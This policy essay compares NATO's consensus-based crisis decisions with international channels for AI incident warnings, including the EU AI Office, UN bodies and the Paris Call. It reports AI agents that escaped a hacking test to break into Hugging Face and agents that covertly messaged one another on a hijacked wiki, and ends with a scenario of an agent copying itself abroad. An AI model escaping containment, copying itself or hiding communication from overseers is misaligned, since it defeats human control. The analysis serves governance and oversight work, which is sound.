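Franklin Miller, who spent three decades on nuclear policy in the Pentagon and the White House, warned in Dodge in 2024 that consensus could "paralyze and even undo" the alliance in a crisis. He argued that the rule had suited 12 like-minded founders but was dangerous among 32 members, some of whose leaders were friendly to Vladimir Putin. A simple calculation supports his point about size: if each of 32 governments were independently 95 percent likely to be ready on a given day, all would be ready 19 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for 15 governments.

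In the Atlantic Council's *NATO's decision process has an Achilles' heel*, Miller and two former diplomats, Eric Edelman and David Manning, described how one ally could block a response. In their scenario, Russia sends several hundred soldiers without insignia to seize a city in a member state and masses troops at the border. The victim invokes Article 5, but one government close to Moscow refuses to agree. The others try to form a coalition, but they cannot use NATO's command arrangements, and the Russian army crosses the border. To prevent this, the three wanted a majority vote on Article 5.

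Their recent examples are weaker than the scenario. Turkey and Hungary extracted concessions by delaying the admission of Finland and Sweden, but the treaty requires unanimity for new members, so the proposed reform would not have helped. The Atlantic Council's *NATO Reform and Decision-Making* attributes their other main precedent, the 2003 dispute over Turkey, to a deeper disagreement about strategy between Europe and the United States rather than to the decision-making process. But the committee that the allies used to get around that dispute no longer exists.

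NATO says that consensus is a fundamental principle, that consultation is the basis of collective action, and that it has "different structures in place to make swift decisions during a crisis". The record partly supports this last claim, since the allies agreed within a day in September 2001 and again in February 2022. In both cases, however, the attack was already plain to everyone and no member had a reason to protect the attacker, so neither case tests Miller's fear.

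Changing the consensus rule would probably be lawful. Another Atlantic Council article argues that the treaty's drafters deliberately left the Council free to set its own procedures. But a majority could not order an outvoted government to send its troops or open its railways, and a government determined to help Moscow would presumably do neither. A majority vote could, however, let the members willing to fight use NATO's headquarters and plans.

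SACEUR also commands the American forces in Europe in his national capacity, so willing allies might be able to fight under him without the Council's approval, provided the United States was one of them. About 80,000 American troops are usually in Europe. The Trump administration intends to reduce that number, and the Pentagon's review of troop levels, due in December 2026, is late.

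## Who receives international warnings about AI, and what they can decide

In NATO, a warning of war went to the Council, which decided by consensus. A warning about AI can go through several international channels, most of them created since 2023 to track the risks of the most capable models, often called frontier models. Many of these models now work as agents, which carry out long computer tasks without a person directing each step.

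Most channels for international warnings about AI just pass on information. Only the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), can both require AI companies to report to it and give them orders.

### Reports by scientists

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the first AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred independent experts contribute. Some thirty governments, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries), nominate advisers who comment on drafts. The experts decide what the report includes, so no government can remove a finding. The report describes risks and possible safeguards but does not recommend policies.

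The experts launched the 2026 edition at a summit in New Delhi, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Safety and Enforcement* (2026). The report goes to every government and to the public, and nobody has to reply. The evidence changes too fast for a yearly report to keep up, so the writers have also published shorter updates between editions.

The UN has a similar arrangement with a wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's work with companies and researchers. The first two sessions were scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly can decide by majority, and it appointed the panel in February 2026 over American objections. But the Dialogue ends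 with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs, and both bodies deal only with civilian uses of AI.

These reports suit slow trends, such as a steady improvement in models' hacking skills, but work poorly in an emergency. If something alarming happened a week after one edition came out, the next could be almost a year away.

### Institutes and questionnaires

Government institutes that test AI models are more likely to notice a danger early. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed a network of these institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The member countries are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The institutes compare testing methods and run joint tests. Each answers to its own government, and no rule requires an institute to tell the others if it finds something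 dangerous.

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, asks companies for information instead. Its Hiroshima process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 companies have been able to fill in a standard questionnaire on how they follow the code, including how they look for risks and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers, and about twenty organizations took part in the first round. The questions are about general practice, so a company that had just lost control of an agent would not use the questionnaire to report it.

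China has started a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed up to it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, which found the plans short on specifics.

### The Paris Call

The newest channel is a set of promises in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which a group of governments and companies signed on November 9, 2026, after a meeting with French president Emmanuel Macron. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reported an early list from the Canadian prime minister's office with six countries, ten companies and several nonprofits. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. The declaration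 is open to new signers, which explains the added countries but not why the second list has one fewer company. Both lists include OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, but neither includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

The signers call rapid alert systems "essential" and see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI, and other early signs of serious harm. This definition is broad because a warning can be due before anyone is hurt.

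The signers of the Paris Call only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They have not settled whom to call, what counts as serious, or how soon a company must report. The French group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

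Some of the other promises are more definite. Governments are to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, and developers are to build ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. If a signer doesn't keep these promises, the others can complain but cannot force it to comply.

### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever the company is based. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the main duty for models that could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The provider must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice accept firmer deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity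 breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since passed a narrower reporting law.

The AI Office also takes warnings from people outside the companies' management. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for employees who want to report violations and another for complaints from the public. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and, under the Act, can send a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

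The duty to report dates from August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce it only since August 2, 2026. Its powers come in three steps, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as meant to escalate. The AI Office starts by demanding documents and information. It can then evaluate the model, and the company must give it access. Finally, the Commission can require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model on the European market, or withdraw it. A company that refuses or supplies incomplete information risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

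The Commission can do all this without asking the EU's 27 governments to agree. It informs a board of their representatives, but no single member can delay an investigation by objecting. A company that disagrees has to go to court.

In practice the office has relied mainly on informal talks with companies, and it plans to use its formal powers where those talks fall short, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*. Its unit for evaluating frontier models had 36 people when the new powers took effect. The office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

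A company must report and answer questions, but the Commission does not have to act on what it receives. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that a report requires no enforcement step. The Commission may also use its powers after an alert from the expert panel, but it does not have to.

| Channel | Who sends warnings | Who receives them | Whose agreement is needed | What it can order | Deadline |
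|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts | Governments and the public | The experts who write it | Nothing | One edition a year |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts | All UN members | The panel, for its report; the co-chairs, for the Dialogue's summary | Nothing | One report a year |
| Network of government institutes | The institutes | Each other and their own governments | Each institute, for itself | Nothing | None |
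| G7 reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | The OECD, which publishes the answers | The company | Nothing | None that binds |
| Paris Call | Companies, governments and whistleblowers | Other signers | Each signer, for itself | Nothing | None |
| European Commission | Companies, its expert panel, whistleblowers and the public | The AI Office | The Commission alone | Information, access to models, safety measures, withdrawal from the market, fines | "Without undue delay"; 5 or 15 days for companies that signed the code |

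### Who heard about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

OpenAI staff received the first warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, two weeks before the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. An internal team had noticed some of the same behavior in late May. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the significance of this behavior was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July.

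| Date in 2026 | Who learned or acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's staff on call | Received an alert and let the test continue |
| July 16 | The public | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an AI agent |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI's security team | Found the activity, began stopping the tests and traced the break-in to OpenAI |
| July 21 | Hugging Face and the public | OpenAI disclosed its role |
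| By July 31 | European Commission | Confirmed that OpenAI had briefed it |
| August 10 | California's legislature | Heard from state officials that the law had required no report |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Received formal requests for information from the AI Office |
| December 6 | European Commission | Was still assessing the replies |

Hugging Face's own staff had already detected and contained the attack when the company learned that OpenAI was responsible, ten days after the agents started running code on its servers. OpenAI's first announcement (OpenAI, 2026) mentioned Hugging Face, a safety committee of OpenAI's board and the maker of the vulnerable software, but named no government among those it had told.

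On July 31 a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during tests, had both informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public" (Foo, 2026). If this holds for OpenAI's case, the Commission knew by July 21, about a day after the company made the connection. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, said "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both statements can be true, because the law requires companies to report to the AI Office, and the office apparently did not tell Parliament before OpenAI published the news.

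It is less certain whether OpenAI had a legal duty to tell the European Commission. The duty applies to models on the market, and the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the law covered this incident but might not cover future ones. It probably covered this one because agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released, also took part. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report.

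In California, OpenAI's home state, a 2025 law called SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing on August 10, an official from that office said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had explained in July why this was likely. SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, which take effect in 2027, define four kinds of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.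 All these conditions must be met, and establishing them takes the kind of information a report is supposed to supply.

Arnold and Llerena propose asking companies to report anything that would change the government's view of the risks, including security failures in unreleased models. They say most reports could be periodic and brief, with fast ones reserved for emergencies, to avoid flooding officials with minor cases.

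California receives periodic summaries of how companies assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Officials could have learned from such a summary that OpenAI was running unreleased models, but it cannot replace a call when one of those models escapes.

No intergovernmental body had to make a decision about the incident. The UN panel, the network of institutes and the G7 had no procedure for referring the case to them. The UN Security Council, which can bind every member state, held a meeting on AI on September 23 but was not obliged to take up the incident. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the urgent decisions themselves, including stopping the tests, closing off the servers and locking away the model. The immediate danger had passed before any government could have objected or agreed.

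The Commission acted later and by choice. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes Euronews' reporting that the AI Office sent its requests after finding the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed this in October, about twelve weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

Bloomberg's sources say formal proceedings, the next step, could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that the Commission has so far sent only the requests. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that it applies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal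 research. The Commission would presumably have moved faster without the exemption, but it had no deadline either way.

Two other OpenAI incidents suggest that reporting is uneven. In the spring, the company's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. Two days later the Commission said it had received a report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard. In a separate case that month, known as RubyGems, OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

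The five-day deadline would have helped little with the wiki. If the five days start when a company learns what its model has done, OpenAI had until July 25 to report the Hugging Face break-in and met that date comfortably. But they would not have started for the wiki while nobody at the company had noticed the agents, and nobody at the AI Office was in a position to notice them either.

### The proposals of November 2026

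On November 23, two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His is the first of these efforts to set a deadline, but the deadline is only for writing the framework, and he cannot make governments meet it. A treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. A General Assembly resolution could pass by majority vote, but it would only be a recommendation.

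Britain plans to work through the G20, a group of the largest economies, which it will chair in 2027. After the Paris meeting, the government already wanted to take international AI standards there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

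The G20's advantage is that the United States and China are both members, so a compact could reach the governments of the countries where most frontier models come from. But its leaders adopt statements by consensus, and these are not legally binding. Either government could weaken the section on incidents before signing, or sign it and change nothing at home. Even a full compact would have changed the events of July only if it had led the United States to pass a reporting law, since the country has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

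Governments could share the reports they already receive without waiting for either plan. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries once they have signed a confidentiality agreement. But California officials may pass incident reports only to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal database. So if OpenAI had reported the break-in to California, that provision would not have let officials forward the report to Brussels or London.

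## What NATO's experience does and does not imply for AI warnings

If California could forward incident reports to Brussels and London, officials there would hear of a danger sooner. NATO's experience suggests that this might not be enough. The CIA expected to report a large Warsaw Pact mobilization within a day, yet the analysts of 1975 thought NATO would take about two weeks to begin its own. Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

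1. A warning helps only if the people who receive it can decide what to do in time.
2. A body that works by consensus moves at the pace of its most reluctant member.
3. Serious AI risks may leave little time to decide, or an unknown amount.
4. Governments should therefore agree beforehand on the measures that particular warnings will call for.

### Can a warning help if nobody decides anything?

A warning can be useful even when its official recipient does nothing. Hugging Face's staff contained the July 2026 break-in before any government had a say, and the judges in the 1975 study expected central European governments to start preparing before the Council approved anything. Health officials also count on this effect. In *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*, Jee (2020), a member of that committee, writes that one purpose of declaring an emergency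 was to alarm countries with weak health systems so that they would prepare promptly.

A warning can work without a collective decision when each recipient can protect itself. A hospital that hears of a new AI hacking technique can fix its own software, but it cannot switch off a model running on servers abroad. A warning therefore needs a timely decision mainly when only someone else, or several governments together, can stop the danger.

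A single recipient can also be slow to act on a warning. OpenAI did not have to wait for governments to instruct their ambassadors, but it still took about three weeks after the alert of June 27 to begin stopping the tests. That is longer than the entire delay the 1975 analysts expected of NATO.

### The most reluctant member

The Belgian ambassador complained in 1962 that NATO would move at the pace of its slowest government. This was true when the Council acted as a body, but governments could also approve alert measures individually. West Germany needed no other ally's agreement to put its forces under SACEUR at an earlier stage, a decision that the German delegation to NATO (1962) announced by letter.

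Hardly any existing AI body fits the ambassador's description, because most cannot issue orders and the European Commission decides alone. His complaint would apply, however, to the compact that Britain wants from the G20, whose leaders work by consensus.

However, there is a limit to what countries can achieve by deciding separately, and it could be lower for AI than it was for NATO. If one of ten national corps had stayed at home in a European war, the other nine could still have fought, though with a gap in the line. If an AI system has copied itself to data centers in ten countries and nine of them shut it down, the copies in the tenth can spread again. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers international coordination essential for such incidents and notes that the alternative is for some states to violate others' sovereignty.

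### How much time there would be

Some AI harms develop slowly enough for even slow-moving committees to respond. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes "standing conditions", harms that continue at a low level among many people and have no clear beginning. One of its examples is OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If governments took a year to agree on a response, people would suffer in the meantime, but the governments could still act.

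Other incidents might last hours. Gruetzemacher thinks that some losses of control could happen faster than people can decide what to do. In that case neither a powerful official nor a committee could respond in time, and only automatic safeguards would help. Agreement among governments matters most for dangers that unfold over days or weeks, as the July break-in did.

Nobody can be sure at the start which kind of incident has begun. American analysts could calculate the least time the Warsaw Pact needed to attack, because it first had to call up men and move divisions. Analysts have no similar timetable of visible preparations that an AI system must complete first, and a copy of a model travels as fast as the network can carry it.

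The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) concluded from this uncertainty that the US government should focus on keeping policymakers aware and responding quickly. The uncertainty supports modest early precautions more than drastic ones. American intelligence agencies gave similar advice in 1984 about tentative warnings of war.

### What carries over from NATO

NATO's analysts might have mistaken war preparations for an exercise, and evidence about AI is at least as ambiguous. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. They add that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. An agent that escapes from a test may have done so because of a careless gap in one company's software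 or because of a tendency that other models share.

False alarms would also do harm. Ministers who ordered a widely used model shut down for a week would have to justify the decision to the businesses that relied on it. Gruetzemacher warns that, in an extreme case, shutting off electricity to contain an AI system could disable life support equipment. He expects leaders to authorize drastic measures more readily if they have prepared for the damage. The 1975 model implies that they would then act on weaker evidence.

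Governments would also privately doubt AI warnings, as ministers in Copenhagen or Rome might have doubted an American intelligence summary. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, observes that allies and rivals disagree over basic facts about AI. A country that cannot test frontier models itself would have to trust another government's account of what a foreign company's model had done. It might suspect a commercial motive, which NATO governments seldom had reason to suspect in reports of Soviet tank movements.

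### What NATO had that AI warnings lack

NATO's members disagreed about the Soviet threat, but they all faced the same one. An AI body that covered the main developers would have to include both the United States and China, and each would worry about the other as well as about the technology. If the United States proposed a pause, China might wonder whether the aim was to protect an American lead. Wilkinson and colleagues think the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential models. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the divide as growing.

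Despite this pessimism, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which also announce a dialogue on risks and benefits. The channel needs no third country's approval, but it only carries messages, and the published wording does not commit either side to do anything after receiving one.

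AI also has no equivalent of SACEUR, whose job is to study the evidence and ask for specific measures. His list of measures also showed who had to act. In the study that NATO circulated in 1962, alerting extra signal troops was a measure, whereas tighter control of frontiers was only a "recommendation" to governments. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so an AI expert who wanted to raise the alarm would have to propose measures and argue for them at the same time.

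Minutes from NATO (1962) record that Canada tested its emergency procedures in the NATO exercise Fallex 62 and again within a few weeks, during the Cuban missile crisis. For AI, the research institute RAND runs exercises in which participants play a committee of the US National Security Council facing an AI crisis. These usefully rehearse one government's advice to its president, but NATO's exercises also tested the messages between allied governments.

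The biggest difference may be that NATO's governments owned the tanks they were deciding about, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, hold most of the data on the models' abilities and failures. Officials may therefore learn of an incident late, but the company can stop a model without approval from allied governments.

AI companies have also become a source of warnings. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others made in September. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats such warnings as a reason for urgent international legal work. These warnings are unusually well informed because they come from the people building the technology, but competitors or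 foreign governments may well suspect the companies' motives.

### The case for consensus

A decision made by consensus has authority among those who have to carry it out. In a chapter on past crises, Chatham House found that decisions can come quickly where people accept the authority behind them, and that responses fragment or stall where people contest it. A few powerful governments could order an AI model shut down everywhere, but a country whose hospitals and banks depended on it might refuse.

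Countries without leading AI developers would not necessarily be the ones reluctant to act. At a November 2026 AI safety summit in Barbados, participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, insisted that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted openness about near misses as well as serious incidents, so that countries could learn from one another.

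Consensus also protects against one government's mistake. Suppose, as an invented example, that three governments each misread a harmless incident as an emergency one time in ten, and that they judge independently. If any one of them could order a joint shutdown, 27 percent of harmless incidents would lead to one, compared with 0.1 percent if all three had to agree. But requiring agreement would also make them miss some real emergencies. If each recognized nine out of ten, all three would agree on only 73 percent. Governments relying on the same company's logs would often make the same mistake, which weakens the protection.

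A small group might be a reasonable compromise, because few countries host the leading developers. In Berlin, three powers could send a probe with their own troops, and the right two governments could likewise pause most frontier training. OpenAI has called for a US-led coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*), but without China such a coalition could not stop a Chinese model. A small group also loses its advantage once copies of a model are running in many countries, and countries outside the group would suffer from the group's mistakes without having had a vote.

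### One official who can declare an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an emergency without consensus among its member countries. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report unusual outbreaks that could spread abroad, and each has an office for this purpose that the WHO can reach at any hour (Pan American Health Organization [PAHO], 2023). An expert committee then advises the WHO's Director-General, who alone decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". According to the *Study on major legal issues and solutions in pandemic treaty negotiations*, the Director-General consults the affected country but can declare the emergency if the two still disagree after 48 hours.

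This power made a difference in July 2022, when Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox, then called monkeypox, although his committee was against it by nine to six. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak* quotes him as saying that he had to act as a "tie breaker", though the vote was not tied. According to DW's *Monkeypox* (2022), no leader of a UN health agency had done this before.

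The table compares four outbreaks. The mpox dates come from WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee* and *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*. The delays have different starting points, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Outbreak | Starting point | Emergency declared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, 2014 | Outbreak met the legal criteria in March | August | About five months |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Committee first met on January 22 | January 30 | 8 days |
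| Mpox, 2022 | Committee first met on June 23 | July 23 | 30 days |
| Mpox, 2024 | Committee first met on August 14 | August 14 | Same day |

The Ebola delay is the most instructive case. Guinea's health ministry asked the WHO for help on March 13, 2014, and a laboratory in Lyon identified the virus eight days later. *Learning from Ebola Virus* describes the WHO's first reaction as markedly relaxed and notes that critics had earlier accused the Director-General, Margaret Chan, of alarmism. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* links the hesitation to the organization's overreaction to the H1N1 flu of 2009. No member state could veto an emergency declaration, but the last false alarm was enough to slow the WHO down, much as Betts would have expected of a NATO cabinet that had mobilized for nothing.

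*Popper's Critical Rationalism as a Response to the Problem of Induction* reports that in January 2020 WHO experts wanted more local data before judging the new coronavirus, and that an independent panel later found that faster action had been possible.

Even a prompt emergency declaration by the WHO does not force anyone to act, because its recommendations are not binding. Critics have questioned the composition of the WHO's emergency committee and its use of the criteria, and the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, now declares continental emergencies itself, as *From PHEIC to PHECs* explains. An official with similar power over AI could declare an emergency against the wishes of Washington or Beijing. The declaration would be of little use if the official could not get data from the companies, and the WHO took years to build its network of national offices.

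### A duty to notify

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on nuclear accidents, which took effect on October 27 and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

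The main duty in the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986, text published by the Centre for International Law) applies to a state with an accident that could send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. The state must notify other states that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). No committee has to find that an accident has happened, and the duty applies before anyone abroad has been harmed.

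The convention's weak point is that the state where the accident happened judges whether it must report it. In the fall of 2017, stations across Europe measured radioactive ruthenium in the air. Scientists traced it most probably to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The convention also doesn't require anyone to do anything about an accident beyond supplying information.

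A similar duty for AI would be valuable and quick to use, but it would work only if the government knew about the incident. Nuclear plants report to a national regulator, whereas California's officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report its break-in. Neighbors can also measure radiation themselves, while outsiders may not notice an escaped agent. Outside researchers did, however, find the messages on the German wiki.

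OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that the world urgently needed something like the IAEA for AI. Just Security, a law and policy journal, agreed with the aim but warned against waiting for the "decade-long ratification arc" that had created the agency. That overstates how long treaties take. The IAEA opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and the notification convention was adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. But the disaster had created the opening for that convention. Wilkinson and colleagues expect an AI crisis to create a similar opening, and they want governments to have draft treaties ready.

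### Writing the conditions down

Several groups have begun to work out which AI incidents should lead to which responses. Gomez and colleagues would *escalate* incidents that require governments to act together, issue an *alert* for those that require them to share information, and *discard* those that need no international response. They would escalate an incident immediately, before anyone has shown that it caused harm, if an AI system helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or if a developer loses control of its model. Immediate escalation is modeled on the WHO's rules, under which a country must report even one case of smallpox. By contrast, California's law counts a theft of weights only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

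By these criteria, other governments should presumably have heard about the July break-in as soon as OpenAI understood that its agents had left their test environment. They would still have heard nothing on June 27, because the staff on call did not recognize the alert as a loss of control.

Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents. Five met the criteria for escalation. Two met only those for an alert, including a case of an autonomous agent pursuing the wrong goals. Three met neither, including an alleged terrorist plot involving the poison ricin. Although the drafters had studied the WHO's list closely, their criteria still screened out an event that some governments would surely want to hear about. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, so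 a rule that relies on company reports would have missed them.

AI companies already make conditional promises, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices create such weapons, the developer would strengthen its security, restrict use of the model and monitor that use in real time. A company can take these steps within days, but it usually writes the condition, tests for it and judges the result itself.

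China is moving in a similar direction. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidance for AI services defines four levels of severity. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI adds "yellow lines", which call for extra precautions, and "red lines", which can halt a model's development or release.

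Western rules are graded too. Companies that signed the EU code must report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and California requires a report within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Even rivals could therefore conceivably agree on a shared list of conditions, since the idea would not be entirely new to either side.

Other proposals concern who may act. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give their AI institutes formal powers for a crisis, with democratic oversight and trigger conditions defined in advance. In another chapter of that paper, Chatham House notes that existing organizations can adopt emergency protocols without waiting for states to reach consensus. It suggests extending the protocols of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to shocks caused by AI. *International Agreements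 on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could pause the development of the largest models. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal, asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December.

Governments also need to agree on how a pause would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys the conditions under which existing proposals and treaties would end, and grades several possible ending conditions for an AI agreement. A government might accept a pause more readily if it knew what evidence would be enough to lift it.

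The best objection to this approach is NATO's own experience, since the alliance had a graded list and prior agreement and still expected long delays. In 2014 SACEUR did not use the authority that governments had given him. Signing an AI list would not guarantee action either. But preparation did save Hungary's officials time that year. Agreed conditions would also narrow the discussion to whether a particular event had happened, so ministers could leave aside the harder question of what kind of event would justify action.

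### An illustrative list for AI

The following invented list shows how such an arrangement might work. Its grades loosely follow Gruetzemacher's three classes of response, which run from closer monitoring to shutting down infrastructure. The arrangement would need laws that many governments have not passed.

| Grade | Measure | Who could order it | Is joint approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Save the logs and monitor the suspect system more closely | The company | No |
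| Watch | Tell agreed contacts in other governments within 24 hours | The company's home government | No, if they accepted the rule beforehand |
| Contain | Stop a test or suspend a model | The company or its home regulator | No |
| Contain | Withdraw a model from one market | That market's regulator, such as the European Commission | No |
| Contain | Shut down copies on servers in several countries | Each government on its own territory | Yes, among those countries, on the timing |
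| Emergency | Pause all training runs above a set size | Governments that host the largest developers | Yes, chiefly between the United States and China |
| Emergency | Disconnect data centers or networks across borders | Each government on its own territory | Yes, among the countries that would lose service |

Suppose a company's monitoring tool flags an AI agent on Monday for probing systems outside its test, and staff stop the test within the hour. On Tuesday they find in the logs that the agent had already copied itself to rented servers in three countries. The company tells its home government, which calls the other two by Wednesday. If two of the governments shut down the copies on Wednesday while the third debates until Saturday, the agent has three more days to move elsewhere. If all three had agreed beforehand that a confirmed copy of an escaped agent was enough reason to shut it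 down, they could all have acted on Wednesday.

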